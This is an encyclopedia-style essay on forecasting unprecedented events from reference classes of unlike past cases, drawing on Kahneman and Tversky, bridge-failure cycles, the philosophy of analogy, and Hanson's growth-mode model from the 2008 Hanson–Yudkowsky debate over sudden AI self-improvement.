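# Forecasting unprecedented events by grouping unlike past events

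## What it means to forecast by grouping unlike events

Forecasting by grouping unlike events is a way of judging how an unprecedented event will turn out. The forecaster looks for past events that share some important feature with the new one, however different they look otherwise, and uses their outcomes as a guide. Forecasters ordinarily estimate how likely something is from its base rate, which is how often it has happened among comparable cases. An insurer, for example, counts the fires among similar houses. But an event that has never happened has no base rate of its own. Nobody in 1750 could have looked up how often countries industrialise. The forecaster must therefore either borrow a base rate from other events or reason forward from causes.

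Rare events pose a milder problem than unprecedented ones. Seismologists have only a handful of magnitude 9 earthquakes on record, so their estimate of when the next will come is shaky, but they agree on which earthquakes to count. With a new kind of event, the forecaster must first decide what to count, and two sensible people may decide differently. The economist Frank Knight described both situations in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). A fire insurer has a class of similar buildings and a frequency of fires, which Knight called statistical probability. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no valid basis for classing that decision with others, and can only estimate. Knight doubted that anyone would act on the success rate of factory extensions in general. But he thought the difference between the two situations was one of degree, because nothing is absolutely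 unique and people can always form a class "if the bars are let down" and they interpret similarity loosely enough. This supports forecasting by grouping unlike events, but it is also a reason to be cautious about the method.

### The 2008 debate

In 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and former computer researcher, applied the method to artificial intelligence. In a long series of blog posts, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a scenario nicknamed "foom". The institute later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

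In a post of 18 November 2008, "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Both thought machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not arrive within a century. It might come from hand-written code or from emulation, meaning a computer copy of a real human brain. They also agreed that long-term historical trends are suggestive of the future, though not strongly so. They differed modestly over which route would succeed first, with Hanson favouring emulation and Yudkowsky hand-coding. They differed much more over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1%, and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

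Hanson thought the gap came from the abstractions each man used and how far each trusted his own analysis. Hanson took his from economists who study growth. He wrote that these abstractions make sense of history by "putting apparently dissimilar events into relevantly similar categories", and that together they suggest a single suddenly superpowerful AI is pretty unlikely. His category was sudden speedups in growth, such as the arrival of farming and of industry. He had already used it that June in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) to conclude that the next speedup would bring only moderate inequality between those who got there first and everyone else. By Hanson's account, Yudkowsky was using abstractions of his own that few other analysts had adopted and nobody had tested on a wide range of events, so Yudkowsky had to show why they should count. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson gave him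 too much credit, because the mathematician I. J. Good had proposed the intelligence explosion and numerous AI researchers believed something similar.

"Setting the Stage" does not calculate the 1% figure from the category. Hanson chose the figure by judgement, though the category does support the direction of the forecast.

In October 2005, Yudkowsky and Hanson had already disagreed on a mailing list about whether such comparisons are possible. Hanson's *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) quotes Yudkowsky's argument that no past situation resembled the arrival of AI closely enough, because a forecast from past cases needs data that are nearly independent draws from one distribution. Hanson replied that people make useful comparisons under much looser conditions. As an example, he proposed the class of occasions when someone predicted an event and called it too different from everything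 else to compare.

### The terms

An abstraction is a description that keeps some features of a thing and ignores the rest, so that different things can be compared. Hanson's example was a hammer. Someone deciding whether to hold one up in a lightning storm needs to know that it is long and conducts electricity, but can ignore its price and colour. The colour does matter to someone choosing a wall decoration, who can ignore the conductivity.

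A category is the set of things or events that share the features an abstraction keeps. A hammer belongs with golf clubs and aluminium ladders under the lightning abstraction, but it might belong with a carved mask if the purpose is to decorate a wall.

A reference class is a category of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses as a guide to a new case. A publisher estimating a new novel's sales might use earlier books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. The base rate is the share of cases in the class that had a given outcome. If the bus came late on six of the last thirty mornings, the base rate of lateness is 20%.

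The outside view is a forecast based on the outcomes of similar past cases, ignoring the details of the present case. The inside view is a forecast based on the details and causes of the present case. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* illustrates both with a person who has thirty days to finish a project. The inside view is that the project will take five days, because the person can do a fifth of the work each day. The outside view is that it will take thirty, because the person has finished every previous project just before the deadline.

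People have since come to use "outside view" more loosely. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo listed things he had heard called by that name, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting whatever sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses still involved a reference class, and he complained that the other habits have an undeserved reputation. He also described analogies as reference classes held to a lower standard, with fewer cases and weaker similarities. By that standard, a class of three or four events as different as farming and industry is close to an analogy.

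### Where the outside view comes from

The distinction goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and to an embarrassing forecast by a team Kahneman assembled in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recounts that the team had worked for about a year when he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He ranked the present team slightly below average. Fox's own written estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's because he hadn't thought to use what he knew about other teams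 to forecast this one.

The book took eight more years, and nobody used it. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method. He defends the method on the general grounds that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies and gives a baseline to adjust once details come in.

In a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, wrote of an "internal" and an "external" approach and gave a procedure for combining them. The expert picks a reference class, estimates the spread of its outcomes, makes an intuitive guess about the case at hand, judges how well such guesses usually do, and then pulls the guess toward the class average:

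$$\text{corrected estimate} = m + \rho\,(x - m)$$

Here $m$ is the class average, $x$ the intuitive guess, and $\rho$ the correlation between past guesses and outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its type average 4,000. The editor believes he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, so $\rho$ is roughly $2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$. The corrected estimate is $4{,}000 + 0.6 \times 8{,}000 = 8{,}800$. If his impressions were worthless, $\rho$ would be zero and he should forecast 4,000 for every book. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this procedure as a way to improve practice, and noted that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

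Under the formula, the class average should get most of the weight where people have a poor record of reasoning from causes, which is the appeal of Hanson's approach. But the formula is hard to apply to an unprecedented event, because there may be no agreed class to average and no past guesses from which to measure $\rho$.

Kahneman and Tversky wrote that many prediction problems are "essentially unique", such as forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. They thought experts must rely on the particulars alone in these cases. In the same report, they suggested that forecasters can sometimes get around this difficulty by changing the quantity they forecast. Development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost, but much easier to compare by the percentage by which they overran their budgets, because overruns reflect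 how realistic planners are, and planners have that in common across many fields. Comparing overruns abstracts from the details of each project, much as Hanson does when he moves from particular inventions to growth rates, though his cases are far more varied.

Hanson got the term from a later paper, *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), in which Kahneman and the economist Dan Lovallo argued that decision makers are too ready to treat their problems as unique. Hanson opened his June 2008 post with a quotation from the paper.

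### Five steps

Kahneman and Tversky could start by picking a class, since a publisher has many classes of books to choose from. For an event without precedent, the forecaster has to build the class and defend it, which takes five steps.

1. Choose an abstraction. The forecaster decides which features of the new event are likely to govern its outcome, and drops the rest.
2. Collect the members. This means every past event with those features, including the ones that came to nothing and that nobody remembers.
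3. Summarise their outcomes, as a frequency, an average or a range.
4. Turn the summary into a probability for the new case. With thousands of house fires this is nearly automatic, and with four or five cases it takes further assumptions.
5. Check that the new case belongs, by asking whether it has the features that made the old outcomes informative.

Choosing a reference class involves a trade-off that Kahneman and Tversky described using the example of books. A broad class has more members, so the spread of outcomes can be measured better, but its members may be too varied to help much in forecasting the case at hand. A narrow class allows a closer comparison but may have almost no members.

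### An example from bridges

In 1977, the engineer Paul Sibly and his thesis adviser A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents, in which a handful of famous bridge collapses stood out. The bridges had little in common physically. Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* describes how they failed. The Dee Bridge in Britain (1847), a trussed girder bridge, failed when its cast-iron beams twisted and buckled. The Tay Bridge (1879) was a truss bridge too weak for the wind. The Quebec Bridge (1907), a cantilever, failed when members under compression buckled during construction. Wind set the deck of the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge (1940) moving until it broke up. Around 1970, steel plates buckled in two box-girder bridges, Milford Haven in Wales and West Gate in Australia.

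Sibly and Walker grouped bridge collapses by the history of the design, ignoring materials, shape and the physics of each collapse. In each case, engineers had used a form successfully for years, stretching it further each time, until a factor that had never mattered much before brought the bridge down. The collapses that fit this description occurred in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970. The gaps between them are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years, an average of just under 31.

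In the early 1990s Henry Petroski, a civil engineer at Duke University, extended the series. He suggested that the next dramatic failure would come around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to a tower. He gave no probability, but the past gaps allow a rough estimate. If the cycle is real and keeps to its past range, a failure was almost certain between 1998 and 2003. If such failures instead occur at random at the same average rate, the chance of at least one in those six years is $1 - e^{-6/30.75}$, or about 18%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how much one believes in the cycle, and four gaps are weak evidence for it. Sibly and Walker offered the timing as a point for discussion rather than a serious finding. As a possible mechanism, they suggested that thirty years is about long enough for one generation of engineers to forget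 what the last one knew about the limits of a design.

There was a decent case for including cable-stayed bridges in the class. Their spans were growing, their decks were getting thinner, and several had developed vibrations that their designers had not expected. Yet no completed one had collapsed by the time Petroski returned to the subject in *American Scientist* (2004). He pointed instead to two footbridges. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris swayed so much on its opening day in 1999 that the authorities closed it, and London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after opening in June 2000. One is an arch and the other a low suspension bridge, but the designers of both had overlooked the sideways push of people walking, which had been harmless in smaller footbridges. That oversight fits Sibly and Walker's abstraction well, but the outcome fits much less well, because neither footbridge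 fell down and every earlier member of the class had. Petroski's forecast was also wrong as the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* had reported it, which was that a major cable-stayed bridge would fail catastrophically in or around 2000.

A second candidate came in 2007, when the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed. Petroski had not yet studied the accident in detail when he said in Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* that 2007 "might still be in the range". Brady reports that he later ruled it out because the cause was undersized connecting plates, not a new type of behaviour. That ruling was correct under the abstraction, because the collapse was a rare event of a familiar kind. But the fifth step is much more useful when the forecaster writes down the features and the qualifying outcomes before the outcome is known. The next date in the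 series is about 2030, for which Petroski again named the cable-stayed bridge as the most likely candidate.

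## What makes unlike events relevantly similar

Any two events are alike in some ways and different in others, so a forecaster who groups farming with AI has to say which similarities matter. Hanson discussed this problem in "Abstraction, Not Analogy", a post of 19 November 2008 in the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, where he considered which facts about a hammer matter for many different purposes. Its volume and mass determine whether it is worth carrying in a tool kit, while its weight, hardness and sharpness determine whether it is safe to throw at someone. To guess who will be holding it tomorrow, it helps to know who owns it and whom the owner knows, and the hammer's physical properties hardly matter.

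A hammer's likeness to a mask is useful to someone decorating a wall but worthless for estimating how hard the hammer is to carry. Anyone who relied on it for that estimate would be making a mere surface analogy. Hanson concluded that whether a feature is deep or superficial depends on what it is used for. An analogy is bad when its abstraction gives too little insight for the purpose at hand.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had argued much the same in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972). He thought that calling two things similar tells us almost nothing until someone adds in what respect, because any two things have some property in common. His example was baggage at an airport check-in. A bystander notices the bags' colour and shape, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about their destination and owner, so each would group the bags differently.

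With hammers and suitcases, people have learned from long experience which similarities matter for which purpose, but nobody has that experience with machines that design better machines. Hanson acknowledged that people have a huge stock of abstractions for minds, machines and stories of creation, and so many ways to describe the creation of a machine mind. He used abstractions from growth economics. He had already denied, in *Parsing The Parable*, that his was the only outside view or the best one. He claimed that the abstraction suits the purpose, which leaves open how anyone could tell.

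### Likeness and causes

Yudkowsky, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, replied the next day that abstractions are never neutral, because grouping things together means predicting that they will behave alike. Hanson called his growth transitions "singularities", and Yudkowsky objected that to use one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". A year or so later, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he suggested removing the label, listing the underlying events as bare facts, and seeing how much they still seem to imply about the new one. He thought that without the label, the invention of agriculture implied rather little about AI.

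He also complained that the hammer examples don't support Hanson's argument, because none of them involves forecasting by grouping the hammer with other things. They all rely on the hammer's own properties, which people choose by picturing causes. Hanson had said that volume and mass determine how hard a thing is to carry in a tool kit, but a thin ten-foot pin has little of either and would be very hard to carry. Anyone who hears this immediately adds shape to the list, because they can imagine trying to get the pin into the box.

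Yudkowsky's main example was the death of Socrates. One person predicts that Socrates will die from drinking hemlock because other humans who drank it died. Another has studied his biochemistry and predicts that coniine, the poison in hemlock, will disrupt the junctions between his nerves and muscles. The second person can predict this without ever having seen anyone drink hemlock. Yudkowsky wanted to distinguish grouping things by noticing similarities from grouping them by reasoning about causes. He argued that grouping AI with farming already relies on assumptions about causes to decide which similarities matter, and that Hanson should state those assumptions.

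Forecasting from past cases and forecasting from causes differ less than they seem to, because both extend a pattern from old cases to a new one. People knew that hemlock killed long before anyone had heard of coniine, and their forecasts were good because human bodies are built alike, whether or not the forecasters understood how. The biochemist also relies on a category, organic molecules, whose members have behaved consistently in a vast number of experiments. Yudkowsky more or less granted this in a comment on Hanson's post, where he wrote that causal modelling can deal with an unprecedented thing if it consists of sufficiently familiar parts in a new arrangement. The biochemist's pattern is about parts, which is a real advantage when the parts are as regular as molecules. The advantage is much smaller for self-improving AI, where Yudkowsky was reasoning with concepts such as optimisation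 and insight, which are far looser than anything in chemistry.

That June, in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky had explained why he generally distrusted arguments from similarity. He criticized AI designers who expected a program to be intelligent because it was a highly parallel network, like the brain. Two things that share one property need not share another. A computer chip adds correctly because its maker understood addition well enough to prove that the circuit would perform it, not because its beads of solder resemble the beads of an abacus. In the follow-up, *Failure By Analogy*, he asked why the designers compared their networks with a human brain when they could as easily have picked an earthworm's.

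Neural networks have since become the basis of the leading AI systems, so they turned out to be a poor example. Yudkowsky's reasoning still holds, because many networks that were equally brain-like did nothing intelligent. But the resemblance to the brain was a better hint about which approaches to try than he allowed.

Yudkowsky ended *Whence Your Abstractions?* by asking whether "things that do sudden growth speedups" was really the root of Hanson's category. Hanson replied in the comments that, as he understood it, Yudkowsky's own scenario was a sudden speedup caused by an expanded feedback channel, in a largely self-contained system whose overall capability depends mainly on what it knows. He said economists have studied such systems for decades. His description is more specific than the label because it at least includes a mechanism, and one can ask whether farming, industry and AI all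 have it.

### When a likeness supports a prediction

Philosophers have long tried to distinguish good arguments by analogy from bad ones. Such an argument goes from a better-known case, the source, to a target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual vocabulary, which comes from John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The positive analogy is everything the two cases are known to have in common, and the negative analogy is every known difference. The neutral analogy is the features of the source that the target may or may not share, and the predicted feature is one of these. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited. Mars resembles Earth in orbiting the Sun, turning on an axis and having moons (positive), while life on Mars was an open question (neutral).

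Listing more ways in which AI resembles farming strengthens an argument from analogy only if those similarities bear on the prediction. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the chance that they agree in a further one is about 90%. But there is no fixed way to count properties, and many of them are irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, behaves logically just like "is the same length as", among line segments. Swans of the same colour flock together, but it would be absurd to expect the same of lines of equal length.

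Hesse required the features shared by the source and the target to be causally related, in the source, to the predicted feature. She rejected an analogy once someone had shown that the target lacked something essential to that relation. For example, physicists had made great progress by treating heat as a fluid. On Hesse's account, the analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

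Her causal requirement is probably too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including the colour of its light, its crooked path and its smell of sulphur. He guessed that lightning would also share a thirteenth, attraction to metal points. He knew of no cause connecting this property with the other twelve, but they went together very regularly. Franklin could also test his guess by experiment, which someone forecasting a one-time transition cannot do.

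Psychologists have approached the matter through the way people match two cases. Dedre Gentner's theory of structure mapping holds that an analogy depends on shared relations, and that shared surface features count for little. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, use the comparison of an electric circuit with a plumbing system. A wire doesn't look like a pipe, but the same relation holds in both:

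$$\Delta v = iR \qquad\qquad \Delta p = \dot{V}k$$

The voltage difference $\Delta v$ along a wire is the current $i$ times a resistance $R$, and the pressure difference $\Delta p$ along a pipe is the flow of water $\dot{V}$ times a constant $k$. Voltage corresponds to pressure, and current to flow. According to Gentner's *Analogy* (2025), people tend to prefer matches like this one, where causes or equations connect the relations into a system.

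By this standard, Hanson's category is reasonable. A wheat field and a steam engine look almost nothing alike, but each was part of a system in which greater capacity helped to produce more capacity. The comparison rests on that shared process, so the visible differences between farming and software don't weaken it.

Yet two cases can match closely in structure and still mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of arguing that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Present-day Mars matches Antarctica more fully than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago because it is colder. But cold works against life, so the warmer ancient Mars was more likely to support it. Matching alone cannot show which shared relations help produce the predicted outcome and which hinder it.

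The philosopher John Norton has concluded that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and that facts particular to each case justify the inference. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and inferred that the moon had mountains, because on Earth the rising sun lights the peaks first. His inference was justified because light and shadow work the same way in both places. Norton's view explains why Galileo's argument was strong, but it helps less when nobody knows whether such a fact exists, which is what people dispute about the analogy between AI and farming.

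Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry and so has a stake in its verdicts, has proposed a test that requires less than a general rule. Someone arguing from an analogy must first state a clear connection, within the source, between the known similarities and the predicted one. Bartha calls this connection the prior association, and it may be a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, meaning that no feature it depends on is known to be missing there.

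Bartha gives an example from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To assess this guess, Bartha would list what the proof for rectangles uses and check whether any of it is missing in three dimensions. Counting the ways in which boxes resemble rectangles won't help. An argument that passes Bartha's check gains what he calls prima facie plausibility, which means that its conclusion deserves investigation, not that it has a particular probability.

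### Farming, industry and AI under Bartha's test

The claim that farming and industry are like AI cannot be tested as it stands, because it makes no prediction. Hanson drew several predictions from the comparison, and the one that mattered most in the debate was that the gains would spread fairly widely. In this version of the analogy, the source is farming and industry, the target is AI that can improve itself, and the shared feature is a large, sudden and lasting rise in the growth of the world's overall capacity.

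A growth speedup does not by itself spread the gains evenly. Hanson also counts the arrival of humans as a speedup, and its gains were much less equal. So the prior association that supports this prediction cannot rest on the speedup alone, even though that is the feature that defines his category.

Hanson had supplied a better candidate in "Friendliness Factors", a post published three days before "Abstraction, Not Analogy". It lists about fifteen things that affect how far the winner of a competition pulls ahead. The lead shrinks, for instance, when competitors can learn about one another's work, share technical standards or buy inputs from each other. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, while farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the latter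 two. The repaired argument is that gains spread in farming and industry because innovations leaked, and that gains from AI will spread because its innovations will leak too.

Yudkowsky accepted this connection. In the comments he agreed with every factor on Hanson's list and added a few, including how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further. His account of the origin of life, published three days later, also fits. In it, the first replicating molecule took over the world, and no other replicators existed to share its improvements. Leakage therefore accounts for both the lopsided outcomes and the milder ones, which is some evidence for it, though from very few cases.

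Once the connection is explicit, most of the similarities and differences between AI and farming become irrelevant. The comparison depends on whether innovations in AI would leak, and Yudkowsky argued in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" that they mostly would not. He observed that nobody writing an AI program in 2008 bought ready-made learned knowledge to plug into it. Two programs that had each formed a concept of an apple would store it in different internal forms, so neither could simply use the other's knowledge. It is also much easier for a program to change its own code than to sell the change to a program written differently. Human brains, which nobody can upgrade, could not use such changes at all. He allowed that programs built on the same architecture might, with a fair amount of work, share what they learned, and that very general insights could be worth selling.

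If Yudkowsky was right, the analogy has a critical gap and fails. But Bartha's test depends on whether the gap is known, and in 2008 it was not. Yudkowsky was extrapolating from the AI programs of the day, and said that anyone who expected things to change would have to make the case. Hanson did not see why AIs should build on their own successes any more than human teams with good tools do. So the repaired argument passed, and it was reasonable to take seriously the idea that AI's gains would spread. This conclusion is much weaker than Hanson's estimate that a single AI had less than a 1% chance of suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful.

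The test gives a different result if the prediction is that AI will cause a speedup at all. Hanson chose the members of his category because they sped up growth, so the category can't be evidence that the next candidate will do the same. That forecast needs a category of new developments that might have sped up growth, including all those that didn't. Hanson in effect switches to such a category in *Foom Debate, Again*, where he writes that many dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but growth rates rose greatly, suddenly and sustainably only three times. He concludes that one more new factor, such as the ability of AIs to redesign their own minds, is unlikely to cause another such rise. He makes an exception for a factor that is unusually powerful according to the relevant theory, and Yudkowsky's whole argument is that AIs' ability to redesign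 their own minds is such a factor.

### Vetted abstractions

Bartha's test needs a trustworthy connection to start from. Hanson's advice on finding one, in a post of 3 December 2008 called "Test Near, Apply Far", was that people should test abstractions where they know a lot before using them where they know little, because abstractions are far too easy to invent. Companies sometimes asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that any doubts about the markets should be settled on topics with many similar forecasts over a short time and rival methods to compare. Likewise, an astronomer who explains the empty regions of the distant universe by a new kind of matter should look for some of it nearby.

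*Vet Abstractions*, a later post, describes ways to test an abstraction, such as applying it to known examples to see whether its claims hold, or checking that it agrees with a related abstraction where both cover the same case. Hanson admits that there is no general procedure and that each academic field has its own methods. For AI, he thinks most of the abstractions should come from growth economics, because it deals with the broad capacities of whole economies, while other studies of growth mostly deal with narrower systems.

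Goodman had reached a similar position from a puzzle about prediction. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he invented the word "grue". Suppose it applies to anything that someone examines before 2050 and finds green, and to anything else if it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who projects "green" expects the first emerald out of the ground in 2050 to be green, while someone who projects "grue" expects it to be blue. The evidence to date fits both predictions equally well. Goodman preferred "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. Hanson's demand is close to this, but he wants the past uses to have been tests.

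That difference matters because a long history of use is not enough to make an abstraction trustworthy. A reader of *Vet Abstractions* objected that medicine before the twentieth century also had a respected community of experts who had used their concepts for generations, and that much of that medicine was wrong. A community's trust in an abstraction is evidence that it works only if the community would have noticed the abstraction failing.

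Yudkowsky answered Hanson the day after "Test Near, Apply Far", in "Underconstrained Abstractions". He agreed that one should use testable concepts where possible, but pointed out that the same history usually supports several abstractions at once. His example came from growth economics itself. An influential theory treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. If there are $N$ ideas and people combine them three at a time, the number of possible combinations is

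$$\frac{N!}{3!\,(N-3)!}$$

which for 100 ideas is already 161,700. The theory then observes that there will always be far more combinations than people to explore them, so the number of explorers sets the pace of growth. Yudkowsky's objection was that only this last proposition does any work. Any other account on which ideas outnumber explorers would fit the data equally well, so a good fit tells us nothing about whether ideas really come from combining threes. Hanson asked in return whether a few unrealistic features made the whole field useless as a source of abstractions, or no better than Yudkowsky's own. Yudkowsky said no, and that the theory might be fine for its usual purposes.

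The problem becomes serious when rival abstractions imply different forecasts for the new case. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could be a pattern in calendar time or in the amount of thinking that chip designers do. While human designers think at a steady speed, both descriptions fit the record about equally well. But suppose the doubling time is two years and the designers are computer programs that think a hundred times faster. The next doubling would still take two years if the pattern is in calendar time, but only about a week if it is in the amount of thinking and nothing else delays the work. As with green and grue, we cannot choose between the descriptions from the old data alone, though here there are causal reasons to favour one.

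Yudkowsky pressed Hanson on which vetted abstraction he would use for a case like this. Hanson pointed to his own paper on economic growth with machine intelligence, which he called early and crude. It applies one of the simplest standard growth models to computer-based workers. Yudkowsky read it and objected that it left out minds that think faster than humans. He also asked how many new assumptions one can add to a standard model before it stops counting as vetted. Hanson replied that economists normally combine the number of workers, their hours, their training and their speed into a single quantity of labour, but he conceded that research might reasonably need its own treatment of speed. He never gave a criterion for when a modified model stops counting as vetted, and without one it is easy to be strict only with models whose conclusions one dislikes.

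For some events, no test on nearby cases would have been enough. Yudkowsky asked how someone could have forecast the arrival of human intelligence using only abstractions they could have tested beforehand. Hanson replied that some observers might well have had too little evidence to make a decent forecast.

Vetting can show that an abstraction has consistent implications, that the connection it describes has held in varied cases, and that nobody made it up to reach a particular conclusion about AI. It cannot show that the connection will hold outside the conditions tested, or choose between abstractions that passed the same tests. The most useful tests are therefore on nearby cases where competing abstractions predict different outcomes. The argument about leakage can be tested this way, because one can measure, well before any AI can redesign itself, how long competing AI developers take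 to match each other's improvements.

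## Hanson's category of growth transitions

Hanson's comparison of AI with farming and industry began as an attempt to fit one curve to all of economic history. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) described that history as a sequence of growth modes, meaning long periods in which output grows at a roughly constant rate. Output was then doubling every 15 years. He wrote that, if history was a guide, the economy might move within about fifty years to a faster mode, with a doubling time between one month and four years. Two years later, his preferred estimate of that doubling time was about two weeks.

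### The data

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised May 2000) uses 54 estimates of world output from two million BC to the present. Because nobody recorded output for nearly all of that time, the economic historian Brad DeLong had inferred it from population. He reasoned that most people lived near subsistence until the last century or two, so higher output mostly meant a larger population. Hanson therefore measured output by the number of people it could support at subsistence level. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes him as the first to study output over such a long period, where others had studied population. However, the output and population series are nearly the same before about 1800.

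Only two of the 54 estimates are older than 10,000 BC, although more than 99% of the period falls before that date. The two estimates are about ten thousand people in two million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC. Hanson used them to replace three earlier figures that DeLong had used, all from one speculative source published in 1960.

Hanson also wanted a growth mode from before there were humans, and took it from the fossil record. Since animals became common about 550 million years ago, the mass of the largest one has doubled roughly every 70 million years. Brain size relative to body size has doubled roughly every 50 million. This measure compares the brain with the two-thirds power of the body, so the growth of the largest brains, in doublings per million years, is

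$$\frac{1}{50}+\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{70}\approx\frac{1}{34}$$

That makes one doubling every 34 million years, or about 16 in all.

### Adding up growth modes

The simplest way to model a sequence of growth modes is to add them together. Suppose someone has $1,000 in an account paying 1% a year and $1 in another paying 10%. The total grows at about 1% for decades, but the small account overtakes the large one after about 81 years, and the total's growth rate then approaches 10%. In Hanson's model, farming starts as a small, fast-growing part of the hunting economy, and industry starts the same way within the farming economy.

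A sum of three such terms fitted the data visibly badly. Four terms fitted well, but one of them was a mode that began in 1730 and doubled every 58 years, and Hanson could not say what it was. He suspected that it was there only because industry had arrived more gradually than a plain sum allows. So he tried a formula that economists use to describe how well one input can stand in for another, called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

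$$C(x,y,a) = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

Here $x$ is the older part of the economy and $y$ the newer part. When $a = 1$, the formula is the plain sum. The effect of other values is easiest to see in the growth rate. If the old part grows at rate $g_x$ and the new part at $g_y$, the whole grows at

$$g = \frac{x^a g_x + y^a g_y}{x^a + y^a}$$

This is a weighted average of the two rates, and $a$ controls how fast the weight shifts from the old rate to the new one as $y$ outgrows $x$. If $a$ is very large, the economy switches to the new rate almost as soon as $y$ overtakes $x$, while if $a$ is close to zero, the weights hardly change and the transition takes a long time.

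The best fit had $a = 2.4$ for farming and $a = 0.094$ for industry. Hanson read a high value as a sign that the new mode replaced the old one, which makes sense for farmers and hunters who competed for the same land. He read a low value as a sign that the two modes helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories improved farming. With these values, the weight on the new growth rate takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90% for farming, and about 430 years for industry.

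| Mode | Doubling time, four-term sum | Doubling time, CES | Became dominant, CES | Halvings of the previous doubling time, CES | Doublings during the mode, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 | 7.6 |
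| Unnamed | 58 years | – | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 2020 | 7.2 | more than 9.2 |

The farming figure agrees with DeLong's later *Ensorcelled by þe Devil of Malthus*, which gives population growth of 8% a century from 3000 BC to 1500, or a doubling about every 900 years. This is hardly an independent check, since Hanson's data came from DeLong.

Hanson extrapolated from an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which was itself a forecast, because nobody has ever seen the world economy double that fast. In the CES fit, the industrial part of the economy only catches up with the older part in 2020, so growth around 2000 was still a blend of the two rates. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson explained that the economy was slowly approaching a real industrial doubling time of about six years.

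### The next doubling time

To get from the table to the future, Hanson assumed that the size of each speedup is a draw from the same unchanging distribution. The doubling time had halved between 7.2 and 7.9 times at each transition, so it should halve about that many times again. Since 6.3 years is about 329 weeks,

$$\frac{329 \text{ weeks}}{2^{7.3}} \approx 2.1 \text{ weeks}$$

The other two transitions give 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6% of its previous value. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

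Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision depends on the choice of curve. The four-term sum has as many adjustable parameters as the CES version and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. It gives next doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, close to the range Hanson had announced in 1998. The slower forecasts arise because the four-term sum splits the Industrial Revolution into two modest speedups, where the CES version has one large one. Counting the Industrial Revolution as two members of the category instead of one therefore lengthens the longest forecast from 2.3 weeks to four years.

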